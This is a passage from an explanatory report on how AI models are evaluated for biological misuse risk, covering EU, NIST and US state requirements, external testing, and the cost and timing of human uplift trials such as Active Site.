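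In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test and document its metrics, data and procedures. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard for independent assessors, and its own principles. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes an effort to make biological evaluations comparable across organisations and countries. The group distinguishes tests of a model, a complete system, a set of safeguards and human performance, because each supports a different conclusion.

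### What governments require

Europe's rules go furthest towards demanding good evaluations, while the American state laws mainly demand disclosure.

| Source | Main demand | Rigour or disclosure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Methods that are "at least the state of the art" | Rigour | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| NIST guidance on misuse | Measure and manage the risk of misuse | Rigour, as advice | Voluntary |
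| California's SB 53 | "public reporting of safety evaluations" | Mainly disclosure | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | "public reporting of safety evaluations" | Mainly disclosure | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Paskov and colleagues wrote the quoted summary of the two state laws. They contrast these laws with the EU's AI Act, which requires evaluations of the most advanced models.

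The Code explains how developers can comply with that Act, though they may prove compliance in other ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later. The Commission's powers include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them.

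The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) says that appropriate measures will often have to match the state of the art unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A null result from ten people per group could hardly meet that exception. But "state of the art" sets no minimum sample size and depends on what the field already does. If the best available trial of a given risk has 20 participants, a developer could argue that 20 is enough. Regulators could prevent this by asking for the upper confidence limit and comparing it with a stated tolerance.

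The Code is more specific about elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires testers to minimise the risk of underestimating a model and to match the abilities of the people who might misuse it. The second requirement also concerns coverage, because a test with only novices would not match a threat from specialists. Possible measures include more computing time, better supporting software and further training.

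Developers must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: models already shown to be comparably safe, and cases where a developer can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should have adequate access, which can include the model versions with the fewest safeguards. Outside evaluators reduce the conflict of interest that arises when a developer chooses its own scenarios and limits, but they can't make up for a trial with too few participants.

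NIST, the US standards agency, issued drafts of its voluntary misuse guidance in July 2024 and January 2025. Raman and colleagues note that the guidance recommends studying how general models interact with specialised AI tools. Testing a chatbot alone does not cover this interaction. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also cites the agency's AI Safety Institute in support of tests that resemble real misuse more closely than multiple-choice questions do.

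The state laws instead give developers an incentive to keep their commitments vague. California's law holds large developers to the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that promised a trial of a certain size would have to run it, while one that promised only to "assess" the risk would have much more freedom. Disclosure still helps, but only if it includes the group sizes and results, which outside researchers can use to calculate what a small trial could have missed.

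### Trials that take longer than releases

A legal minimum would be of little use if developers couldn't meet it before a release. Luca Righetti wrote in an essay for METR that developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The Active Site trial, by contrast, took a team of four more than a year, including preparation, and companies released four new frontier models while participants were still in the laboratory.

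Righetti considers the trial's $1.9 million cost a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such a study. He points out that good benchmarks are expensive too, at about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can rerun a benchmark cheaply on every new model, but Righetti notes that models now beat experts on most benchmarks within months.

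A trial large enough to be precise would cost more. Active Site spent about $12,400 per participant. It would need about 700 people for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from the success rate it observed, which would cost $8.7 million if every cost grew in proportion. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so the real figure would be lower. He adds that researchers can easily give participants another model, but measuring that model's effect separately would require another group of people.

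Righetti proposes running trials twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model in between. A trial would show how much uplift accompanies a given set of benchmark scores. A developer could then rely on the last trial for a new model that scored about the same, but not for one that scored much higher. Companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. Where decision-makers need constant evidence, researchers could keep recruiting participants and add new models as they appear.

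This is a better use of trials than attempting one before every release, but it depends on benchmarks where scores can still rise. Two trials a year would also allow few comparisons. If each had only 153 participants, measured uplift could easily fall by chance while the models improved.

If a model just missed one trial, the next would begin six months later and take about two months to finish, and the results would then need to be analysed. Righetti accepts this delay for hosted models when misuse is unlikely, because a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result. He also wants companies to build those safeguards in advance, since recent filters probably took months to develop.

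He says the argument fails when a developer can't reverse a release, when the danger between trials is intolerable or when the next trial is too far away. Suppose a model adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. If its developer corrects the problem after eight months, the added risk is about 0.7%. If the weights are public and nothing else changes, the risk reaches almost 10% over ten years, and a trial after release can't undo the mistake it measures. A developer could instead offer the model through its own service first, and publish the weights only once a trial had put an acceptable upper limit on the uplift.
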